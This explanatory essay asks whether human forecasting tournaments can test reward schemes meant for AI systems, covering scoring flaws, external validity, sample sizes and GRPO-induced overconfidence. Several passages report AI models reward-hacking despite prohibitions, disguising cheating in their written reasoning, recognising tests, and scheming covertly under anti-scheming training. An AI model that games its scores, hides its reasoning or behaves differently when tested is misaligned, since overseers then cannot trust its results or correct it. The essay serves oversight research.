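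Developers can place similar restraints on AI systems by giving them rules. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested how much this helps by training four models on programming tasks whose scoring they could exploit. The instructions ranged from requesting the exploits to prohibiting them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. When models were told not to cheat, their written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. In one case, the reasoning correctly identified the exploits as cheating but described the model's own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. At least two of the models are small by current standards, so larger ones might respond differently.

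Some models exploit the way they are scored far less than others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for R1-Zero. Developers may therefore be able to train a model to have something like a forecaster's scruples. But these results cover only one set of tasks, and METR believes the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

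Organisers can measure how much of forecasters' good behaviour depends on norms by giving two groups the same questions, score and prizes, but telling one group that exploiting the score is welcome and that nobody will learn who did it. If 3% of the ordinary group and 40% of the other group exploited the score, the organisers would conclude that norms had been preventing most of the exploitation. The second group would also be a better stand-in for a trained system that is not restrained by norms.

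Unlike a forecasting platform, a developer can retrain a model that misbehaves. But retraining may teach the model to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping it. For this reason, METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

### Recognising a test

A forecaster knows from the start that the platform is scoring her, and the tournament is the real task. AI developers, by contrast, test a model before release and hope that it will behave the same way afterwards. If the model can recognise a test, good results may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

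Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study carried out with OpenAI, describes training models to read and reason about rules against scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Both organisations warn that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates these results.

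Suppose o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and the training did not change its behaviour when it failed to recognise one. Recognition could then explain the whole fall in covert action from 13% to 0.4% only if the trained model recognised roughly 97% of the tests it had previously failed to recognise. That is a large share, so the training probably changed some of the behaviour as well, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone.

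METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

People can also behave well only while someone is checking. *AI safety seems hard to measure* gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping but ran a sophisticated operation to hide his drug use. It also uses King Lear to illustrate the harder problem that nobody can be sure how someone will use power before they have it. A tournament can't test how forecasters would use power, because they never gain control of the platform.

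A forecasting tournament can test whether people learn to recognise when someone is checking their work. Organisers could announce that they would check the sources in some rationales, but check only those for questions posted on Mondays, without revealing the pattern. Forecasters would receive a mark for each checked rationale. At the end of the season, the organisers would check the rest. If 1% of the rationales for Monday's questions cited invented sources, compared with 6% of the others, some forecasters had probably spotted the pattern and exploited it. The organisers could fix this by choosing the days at random. AI developers have a harder task, because their tests may differ from ordinary use in ways they haven't noticed.

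## What a result with human forecasters can support

People and trained systems differ in many ways, but a difference is a reason to dismiss an experiment with forecasters only if the result depends on it. A drug trial in one city can guide doctors in another city where people speak a different language, because language has no effect on how the drug works.

### Carrying a finding from one group to another

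A finding has external validity if it holds for people or settings outside the study. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observed that researchers mostly discuss the threats to external validity and rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere. They suspected that researchers do this because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

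Their first example is a treatment that researchers test in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose it raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger patients and 30 among older ones. If half of the patients in Los Angeles are older, the average effect is 20 points. If three quarters of New York's patients are older, the average effect there should be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25 points. In general, the researchers take the effect in each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results.

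The researchers can correct for the difference in age because they have measured it. But the correction assumes that a 70-year-old responds to the treatment the same way in both cities, which the data may not confirm. Suppose the researchers had recorded patients' language skills instead of their ages, and found that these differed between the cities. The Los Angeles result needs no correction if the ages are the same and New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, but it does need one if the skills differ because the ages do. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so researchers also need to know what causes the difference.

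Pearl and Bareinboim draw these assumptions in a "selection diagram". A simple one for a forecasting experiment has boxes for the reward, the agent's report and the overseer's verdict. An arrow runs from the reward to the report, because the agent responds to the reward, and another runs from the report to the verdict, because the overseer judges the report. A separate square, labelled "person or trained system", also has an arrow to the report. This arrow means that people and trained systems may respond differently to the same reward.

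The missing arrow from the square to the verdict represents the assumption that an overseer will reach the same verdict on the same report, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This could be wrong if, for example, overseers trust a machine more than a person. If the square pointed to every box, people and trained systems would have no mechanism in common, and we could learn nothing about one from experiments with the other.

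### Proofs about a reward

Sempere and Lawsen's proof about the early-closing flaw involves no psychology, so it applies to AI systems as well as people. If a platform uses the flawed scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. The proof covers any agent that is trying to maximise its expected score and is able to find the best report, but it doesn't establish that a particular person or AI system will find it.

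A proof also applies only to the reward the agent receives. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives the example of a weather forecaster who earns a bonus when her score passes some threshold. Suppose she gets the bonus for a Brier score below 0.05. If she believes rain is 70% likely and says so, she scores 0.09 at best and never gets it. If she says 80%, she gets it whenever it rains. The bonus isn't proper even though the Brier score is, and a developer who rewarded a model in the same way would give it the same reason to exaggerate.

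Mistakes in resolving questions can also make a proper score improper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If a platform gets a random 2% of its resolutions wrong, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an event gets the best expected score by reporting about 98%, because that is how often the platform will record a "yes".

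Proofs about prizes also apply to the leaderboards developers use to compare AI models. Paleka and colleagues note that a single election can decide many questions at once. In an extreme case, two parties are equally likely to win, and 40 questions will all resolve "yes" if one wins and "no" if the other does. An honest forecaster reports 50% on every question and scores 0.25, where 0 is perfect. A gambler who reports 100% on every question has a worse expected score, 0.5, but half the time she gets a perfect score and ranks first. Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether language models were doing this in 2025, because the models' forecasts were not very consistent. A proof can establish that the gamble improves the chance of ranking first, but finding out whether models take it requires observing them.

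### Findings about overseers

Human overseers could keep their role when an AI system replaces the forecaster, so findings about the overseers are more likely to carry over. Experiments on debate provide some evidence of this. Debate made human judges more accurate in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where the debaters were people, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they were language models. The sizes of the two effects are not comparable because the studies used different baselines.

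Developers can also choose their overseers. Most social science has to describe people as they are, but Irving and Askell compared alignment to engineering in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Developers can train judges who need it and leave out any who still judge badly. They can therefore make the real overseers resemble the ones in the experiment, instead of correcting for the difference afterwards.

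However, the overseers will be reading different reports. Suppose judges catch an invented source in 80% of short rationales but only 40% of long ones. If forecasters write short rationales three quarters of the time, judges catch 70% of the invented sources. If an AI system writes short rationales only a tenth of the time, the method that corrected for age in New York gives an estimate of 44%. But length may stand in for something else, as language skills did for age. If the system is also better than the forecasters are at making an invented source look real, judges will catch fewer than 44%.

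### Findings about agents

Findings about how people respond to a reward depend the most on human psychology and are the least likely to hold for a trained system. For example, the top forecasters on Metaculus differed widely in how often they commented even though they all used the same site, so its rules clearly didn't determine how much a skilled person shares. It would be a mistake to treat their median commenting rate as an estimate of how much an AI system would share.

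When a forecaster discovers an exploit, the organisers can check by algebraic proof or simulation whether it would benefit anyone who used it. AI systems may not find the exploit as often as people did, but it will benefit them too unless it relies on something only people can do. Organisers who want to help AI developers should therefore publish a description of each exploit as well as how often people used it.

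### Failures and successes

Irving and Askell expected a scheme's failure in tests with people to be more believable than its success. A more capable agent can presumably do whatever a person did to defeat a reward scheme, and it may also defeat schemes that people can't. For example, the honest player won most of their informal photograph games, but Irving and Askell could not tell whether debate had worked or people were just bad at lying.

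The size of this asymmetry depends on how often a scheme fails for purely human reasons. Suppose researchers think a scheme has a 50% chance of being unsafe for AI, and suppose forecasters defeat unsafe schemes 30% of the time. A safe scheme may still fail with people because they get tired or misunderstand it. The table shows the probability researchers should give to the scheme being unsafe after they see the result.

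| How often a safe scheme fails with people | Chance it is unsafe after a failure | Chance it is unsafe after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 42% |
| 20% | 60% | 47% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, a failure is strong evidence and a success is weak evidence. In the last row, neither tells the researchers anything.

A success is stronger evidence that a scheme is safe when the forecasters are better at finding exploits. If forecasters would defeat 90% of unsafe schemes and only 5% of safe ones, a success would lower the chance that the scheme is unsafe from 50% to about 10%. Organisers can help forecasters find exploits by explaining the scoring formula, giving them time to practise and paying them for every exploit they find.

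A scheme could fail with human forecasters only because people get tired. For example, a platform might make everyone re-enter 100 probabilities each day to keep its forecasts fresh. If most people were copying the previous day's numbers by the third week, the platform would be right to drop the scheme. But an AI system doesn't get tired, so this result would be no reason to reject the scheme for AI.

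Results that involve a misunderstanding are harder to interpret. In Irving and Askell's first computer-science debate, the lay judge believed the liar, probably because the judge had misread the question. The evidence for this is that the honest expert won the second debate, when a judge could ask questions, although that debate was also about a different problem. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that debate favours liars.

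This failure may still matter for AI because it was the judge who misunderstood. Human judges could misunderstand AI debaters too, and a dishonest debater might exploit the confusion. By contrast, a failure caused by tired forecasters would disappear if an AI system replaced them.

When a reward scheme fails with human forecasters, organisers can investigate the cause by repeating the experiment with shorter sessions, a quiz on the rules and a chance to ask questions. If the scheme then works, the first failure was due more to fatigue or confusion than to the reward. Developers should take the failure seriously if rested forecasters who understand the rules still defeat the scheme.

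### How many questions a comparison needs

A tournament with too few questions can easily miss a real failure. Suppose organisers want to know whether a new reward worsens the crowd's Brier score by 0.01, which is the expected increase when forecasts are always 10 percentage points off. They give the same questions to two crowds, pay each crowd under a different reward, and subtract one crowd's score from the other's on every question.

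If the forecasts are a distance d apart and the event has probability p, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of

2d × √(p(1 − p))

For forecasts 10 points apart on an event with a 50% chance, this is 0.1, or ten times the effect the organisers are looking for. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two AI models, and it works equally well for two crowds. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it gives

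n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1² / 0.01² = 784

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The table gives results for other differences, with the standard deviation still at 0.1.

| Difference in Brier score | Questions needed | Years needed at 100 questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 8 |
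| 0.005 | 3,136 | 31 |

With 400 questions, a true difference of 0.01 would on average be twice its standard error, but the organisers would still miss it about half the time. Individual forecasters are also hard to tell apart. According to *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), someone whose typical error is 15 percentage points has only about a 75% chance of beating someone whose typical error is 20 points in a 100-question tournament.

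The organisers need far fewer questions if both crowds answer the same ones, because a surprising outcome hurts both scores and its effect mostly cancels out when the scores are compared. If the crowds answered different questions and each crowd's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the organisers would need 6,272 questions per crowd.

Organisers can often keep luck in the outcomes from affecting their results by comparing the forecasts themselves. Suppose the question is about a draw from an urn with known contents, and the organisers expect a bad reward to shift the average report by 10 points. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 63 forecasters in each group would be enough to detect the shift, provided they can't see one another's answers.

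### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 784 depends on the questions being independent, and questions about world affairs often aren't. *ForecastBench* (2024), which describes a public test for AI forecasters, also assumes independence and acknowledges that doing so may overstate how confidently the test can tell models apart. The test's wide range of topics should limit the problem, but Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic is likely to affect almost every question that matters.

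If the questions come in groups of ten, each about a single crisis, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the organisers need 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or about 2,900. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test for AI models, which had many questions about each passage. The same increase here would multiply the original number of questions by nine, to about 7,000, though forecasting questions may be less closely related than questions about a single passage.

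Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one election can't decide every result. For a tournament, this means repeating the comparison in other years, since asking more questions about the same election won't help much.

### When nobody cheats

Suppose 300 forecasters take part in an experiment and none of them cheats. If a share p of all such people would cheat, the chance of seeing no cheaters among 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. The organisers can therefore be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under it. In a tournament with 9,000 participants, that could mean almost 90 cheaters.

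If nobody in a group of n people cheats, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 people. Asking 300 people to make 100 forecasts each is no substitute, because someone honest on the first question will probably be honest on the others.

The result also depends on how many of the cheats the organisers catch. If their checks detect only half, finding no cheats among 300 people is consistent with a true rate of about 2%. These limits apply only to people like those in the sample, working under the same rules, so they can't be used to bound how often a trained system would cheat.

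### Volunteers and the questions they answer

Tournament forecasters are volunteers, and the people who keep going probably enjoy forecasting or do well at it. They may care more than most people about accuracy or about winning. Randomly assigning them to different rewards makes the comparison between groups fair, but doesn't make the volunteers representative of other people. When organisers recruit the groups separately, as the Good Judgment Project did with its unaccountable forecasters, the comparison between groups is doubtful too.

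The questions are also a selected sample. Paleka and colleagues observe that forecasting sites favour topics their users enjoy, such as sport and cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket. More than half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they counted were about security and defence.

Organisers can correct for the mix of questions in the same way as for age. Suppose a new reward improves the Brier score by 0.02 on questions that are close to a coin toss, but by only 0.002 on questions about rare events. If 80% of a tournament's questions are close to a coin toss and the rest are about rare events, the average improvement would be about 0.016. A government that asks these questions in the reverse proportions should expect about 0.006.

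### Small prizes

Most forecasting experiments offer little money. In the first reciprocal-scoring experiment, each group of about 430 people competed for five prizes of $100, or about $1.17 per person. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that the Good Judgment Project's payments didn't depend on accuracy. If few forecasters exploited the score in such experiments, that is weak evidence about what they would do if more money were at stake.

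Small rewards can still change behaviour. The people competing for those $100 prizes did better when the prizes depended on accuracy than when the researchers chose the winners at random. Some people also misreport their beliefs just to win. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay recalls leading his department's first football prediction tournament with a few games to go. To protect his lead over the head of department, he entered more cautious probabilities than he had calculated.

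Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He estimated how likely a set of answers was to be right, then divided that by the number of competitors likely to give similar answers. His account shows that a contest can lead forecasters to game their answers, but it can't be used to estimate how common this is, because people who play to win are more likely to become winners.

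Simple forms of misreporting therefore appear even when the stakes are low, and organisers can study them cheaply. To study more demanding forms of cheating, they could randomly assign groups of forecasters to prizes of $50, $500 or $5,000. If exploitation rose steadily with the prize, they would have good reason not to trust the scheme with larger sums. If it didn't, they still wouldn't know whether forecasters would exploit the scheme for $1 million.

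### Waiting for outcomes

Paleka and colleagues say that testing a forecaster on real future events can take months or years. An eight-year comparison of two rewards would be little use to a developer who has to choose between them this year.

Asking about past events would be quicker, but the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose organisers in 2026 ask whether something will happen before 2030, and forecasters know that every question in the experiment has already resolved. The forecasters can deduce that the answer is "yes", because the organisers couldn't yet know it was "no". Organisers can prevent this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, but they also need events obscure enough that the forecasters don't remember what happened.

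They could also choose questions that resolve within a week. Fifteen a week would give 780 in a year. But people have little time to find an exploit on a one-week question, and an event that closes the question early does so by only a few days. A reward that worked well on these questions could still fail on questions that stay open for a year.

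## Running the same tests on AI forecasters

Irving and Askell wanted people to stand in for AI systems because the systems of 2019 couldn't argue in ordinary language. A researcher can now ask a model for a probability, read its reasoning, change its reward and train it again. In the student essay *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, Motmans argues that social scientists no longer need scarce and expensive human experts as debaters because they can use language models. Language models should also be able to replace human forecasters in these tests, provided they forecast well enough to be worth supervising.

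### How well AI systems forecast

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, estimated that building the winner took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. But the cup covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

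Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in the spring. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus reports that the bot team's average head-to-head score was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' small lead could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot in the spring comparison.

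The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* had made the same claim for a single system in November 2025. However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also says its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

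AI systems seem weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested this about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on such questions. Experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

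The best AI systems are roughly as good as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. A platform that supervised such a system would have as much trouble judging its forecasts as it has judging a superforecaster's.

### Leaked answers and borrowed prices

A model tested on past events should use only what people knew at the time, but this is hard to enforce. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. The results still gave prominence to US politics, even though the date had no such association until the events of January 2021. Search engines rank old pages using later data, so even a correctly dated article can be a clue to what happened next. A model's official knowledge cutoff is also unreliable, because developers may add later information.

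A leak would be especially misleading in a test of a flawed reward. Suppose a model reports 90% for an event because it has read that the event happened. The organisers might mistake this for the exaggeration that the early-closing flaw encourages. They could avoid the problem by using questions that are still open, or invented events such as draws from an urn.

A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined how much forecasters add to that price. Of 527 entries tested by 11 August 2026, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better.

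The table uses the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| The best AI system, from the company Cassi | 76.6 |

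The superforecasters also had the price, so its availability doesn't make their comparison with Cassi's system unfair. But most of both scores comes from the price, and only about five points come from what the forecasters added. Dominus doesn't claim that the models copied the price, since a forecast can resemble it for other reasons. An organiser who wants to know how a reward affects a model's own judgement should still withhold the price.

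AI tournaments also don't show how models respond to a prize. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with 15 builders of successful bots, who had competed for shares of a $50,000 pool. The money went to the builders, who might program a bot to gamble for first place, but the underlying model gains nothing from winning. A developer has to train a model on a score to learn how the score affects it.

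### Training a model on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and picked a random date on which each had been open.
2. They gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date.
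3. The model reasoned in writing and stated a probability.
4. Its reward was minus the Brier score, so a forecast of 80% earned −0.04 if the event happened and −0.64 if it didn't.
5. The training algorithm made forecasts with relatively high rewards more likely.

The best version of the model also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices.

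The reward was a proper score, but one of the training algorithms made the model badly overconfident. With standard GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's written reasoning put the probability at "almost zero", but its final forecast was 0. When Turtel and colleagues removed one step from the algorithm, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

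In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division causes the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 70% in one attempt and 80% in another.

| | 70% forecast | 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the event happens | −0.09 | −0.04 |
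| Reward if it does not | −0.49 | −0.64 |
| Expected reward | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Expected value after subtracting the group's average | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Expected value after also dividing by the standard deviation | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The 80% forecast beats the honest 70% forecast by 0.05 seven times in ten and loses by 0.15 the other three times, so the honest forecast is better on average. The division makes every win and loss the same size, so only the number of wins matters. The 80% forecast then looks better than the 70% one, and 90% looks better than 80% for the same reason. Training therefore pushes the forecasts towards 100%.

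The early-closing flaw on Good Judgment Open works in a similar way, because there too the weight of a forecast depends on the outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove a general version. If q(k) is the probability of outcome k given the evidence, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the model's rewards when k happens, then with large groups the training aims at probabilities proportional to

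q(k) / σ(k)

(The full formula adds a small constant to σ(k).) With three or more outcomes, this can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one outcome to another.

Ye and colleagues trained a larger model without the division. It searched for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates. They summed its scores across those dates instead of averaging them, which also avoids the early-closing flaw. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions, many of which had more than two options, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. When they put the division back, the Brier score got worse but the model picked the right outcome about as often, so a developer who tracked only the share of correct answers would have missed the damage.

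### Other ways the reward went wrong

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that training for reasoning models usually rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. This gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish a 51% chance from a 99% chance, since "yes" is the best answer in both cases.

The Brier score has a different weakness when a model must name an outcome instead of choosing from a list. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained on the Brier score alone often answered "Unknown" to hard questions. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, naming it with 10% confidence improves the expected multi-option Brier score by only 0.01 over giving no answer. An extra reward of 1 for a correct answer raises the expected gain to 0.11 without changing which confidence is best. With a reward of this kind, the model answered "Unknown"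 only about 4% of the time. Human forecasters also skip hard questions, but usually to protect their average score.

The worst failure came in a project that trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports "consistent reward hacking" and incomplete reasoning when the model learned from rewards alone. The researchers then had it imitate examples of sound reasoning before introducing the reward. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations because their modified algorithm produced some answers that switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-word.

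Turtel and colleagues' model became overconfident even though its scoring formula was sound, unlike the flawed one that forecasters on Good Judgment Open face. The problem came from dividing rewards by their standard deviation in training. People don't do this, so a human tournament could not have revealed it.

### Sandwiching and the agent score difference

In other test grounds, supervisors work with a model directly. One is sandwiching, where non-experts supervise a more capable model and experts check the results. In the first such experiments, people who questioned an unreliable model in a chat gave more accurate answers than either the model or the same people working alone.

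A forecasting version might use newcomers with an average Brier score of 0.22 and a model with a score of 0.15. The newcomers would question the model and then give their own probabilities. If they scored 0.13, they would have corrected some of the model's mistakes, but if they scored 0.18, they would have done better to copy it. Forecasting now has few experts who clearly outperform the best models, but researchers can check the forecasts against outcomes instead. This is an advantage over fields where the only check on a model is a person who may know less than it does.

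Sandwiching measures how good the supervisor's final answers are. It doesn't reveal whether a model would earn more by deceiving her, which matters if a developer plans to train the model on her verdicts. One benchmark for scalable oversight measures this with the agent score difference:

agent score difference = average reward for arguing for the true answer − average reward for arguing for a false one

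Suppose the reward is the probability that a judge gives to the agent's answer. With a single adviser, the judge gives true answers a probability of 0.80 and false ones 0.70, a difference of 0.10. In a debate, she gives the true side 0.75 and the false side 0.25, a difference of 0.50. Both methods reward honesty, but debate rewards it more strongly. A negative difference would mean that the method trained agents to deceive.

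The average difference can be positive even if lying works better on some questions. If the difference is 0.5 on nine questions and −0.6 on the tenth, the average is 0.39, but a model that could recognise the tenth question would do better by lying on it.

Forecasters can't argue for the true answer to a question that is still open, but organisers can compare the rewards for an honest report and the most tempting dishonest one. In the earlier example of an event with a 10% chance in the first two weeks of a year, the tempting report was 74%. With minus the Brier score as the reward, the honest report's reward is about 0.06 lower than the tempting one's under the early-closing flaw and about 0.02 higher under the repaired rule. Organisers can therefore check whether a rule favours honesty before anyone makes a forecast.

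### Checking forecasts against one another

A developer can find some errors before any outcome is known by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a country will leave a treaty by 2050 and, in a separate session, a 55% chance that it won't. These add up to 115% instead of 100%. If the model bet at these odds, someone could sell it a ticket on each outcome for $1.15 in total and pay out only $1 whatever happened.

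The inconsistency also makes the model's forecasts less accurate. Lowering both numbers by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, would improve the sum of its two Brier scores by 0.011 whatever the country did. The developer therefore knows, without waiting until 2050, that the model could have done better.

Other checks use different rules of probability. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050. Conditional forecasts have to fit the overall forecast:

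P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

If a model gives a 50% chance of a new tariff, a 30% chance of a recession with the tariff and a 10% chance without it, its overall chance of a recession should be 20%. If it gives 35% instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. This check is useful for policy questions because it works even if the government never adopts the tariff.

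These checks are easier to run on models than on people. A person who has just said 60% will remember it and answer 40% to the opposite question, but a developer can put each question to a fresh copy of a model that has no memory of the other questions.

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model whose forecasts all followed from the same mistaken theory of recessions could pass every consistency check. If a developer rewarded a model for giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, the model could earn the full reward by answering 50% every time. Consistency checks are good at exposing bad forecasts, but they can't replace a reward for accuracy.

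### What people still contribute

The case for testing models directly is strong. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company's AI system produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Developers can also wipe a model's memory and ask it the same question again under a different instruction. Most importantly, experiments on models remove the need to argue that findings about people also apply to models.

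AI can also reduce the shortage of questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in under a week and resolved them a few months later. Asking that many would have taken the IARPA tournament about 15 years. An expert who checked 100 of the AI resolutions found four errors.

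But relying on a single model for every job can hide errors, because its copies may all make the same mistake. In that project, three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. Claude annulled five of the 1,499 questions, while the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions in her sample should have been annulled. Using models from several developers helps, but people are less likely to share the models' blind spots.

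People also try strategies that a model may not. The Kaggle winner who modelled his rivals' entries changed his whole approach to the contest because of one idea, whereas training can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. Because people care about money and reputation outside the contest, they are better participants for studying bribery or for finding out whether rival companies would accept a fairer test.

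Human and AI forecasters are getting harder to test separately, because many human forecasters now use AI for research. If a participant asks a chatbot how to exploit the scoring formula, the organisers may be measuring the chatbot's ability to find exploits instead of the participant's. They would need to supervise sessions, or at least record which tools participants used.

### The same reward for people and models

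None of these comparisons measures how well findings about rewards carry over from people to models. Metaculus's spring comparison comes closest, since both teams faced the same questions and the same score. But the bots' builders had not necessarily trained any model on that score, and there was no second score to compare it with. A direct test could add models to the randomised comparison of the flawed and repaired early-closing rules:

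1. The organisers again use draws from urns, along with some real questions that are still open. Nobody sees a market price.
2. They pay people under one rule or the other, as before, and train separate copies of the same model on each rule.
3. To test a prize for first place, they have every participant compete against the same recorded set of forecasts. A person who wins gets cash, and a model that wins gets a reward of 1 instead of 0.
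4. After a period of practice or training, everyone answers the same new questions without feedback.

The organisers would then compare the reports. Suppose the honest answer is 10%, the best report under the flawed rule is 74%, and the averages come out as follows.

| | Repaired rule | Flawed rule | Shift, as a share of the 64 points from 10% to 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 28% | 25% |
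| Trained models | 11% | 59% | 75% |

In this example, the flaw affects both groups in the same direction, but it affects the models three times as much. An estimate of the problem in AI based on the human result would be only a third of its actual size.

It would be more useful to test several rewards and see whether those that distort people's forecasts most also distort models' forecasts most. If so, a tournament could help developers choose between rewards, even though it couldn't predict the size of the distortion. The experiment would also test Irving and Askell's hope that comparisons carry over better than absolute results. But with six rewards, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

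If the organisers train the models with GRPO, they should leave out its standard step of dividing each group of rewards by the group's standard deviation. Under the flawed rule, the model's rewards vary 26 times less when the event doesn't happen, which is why exaggeration earns a higher reward on average. The division would cancel this difference almost completely, and models trained on either rule would drift towards forecasting 0% for an event with a 10% chance. The organisers would find no difference between the rules and might conclude that the flaw doesn't affect models, when the algorithm had replaced it with another one.

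The tests would also need more than one training run, because even a thousand forecasts from one trained model reveal little about what training usually produces. Ten runs on each of three developers' models would be much more informative. If the three developers' models differed from one another as much as they differed from people, it would make little sense to ask whether human results carry over to "AI" in general.

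The organisers could also give the scoring formula to another group of models without training them on it. Comparing this group with the trained models would show which exploits models work out from the formula and which they learn through feedback. The organisers could then take the exploits that only people had found, add a few examples of each to the models' training, and see whether the models kept using them. If they did, the human forecasters would have found a weakness in the reward that training alone had missed.
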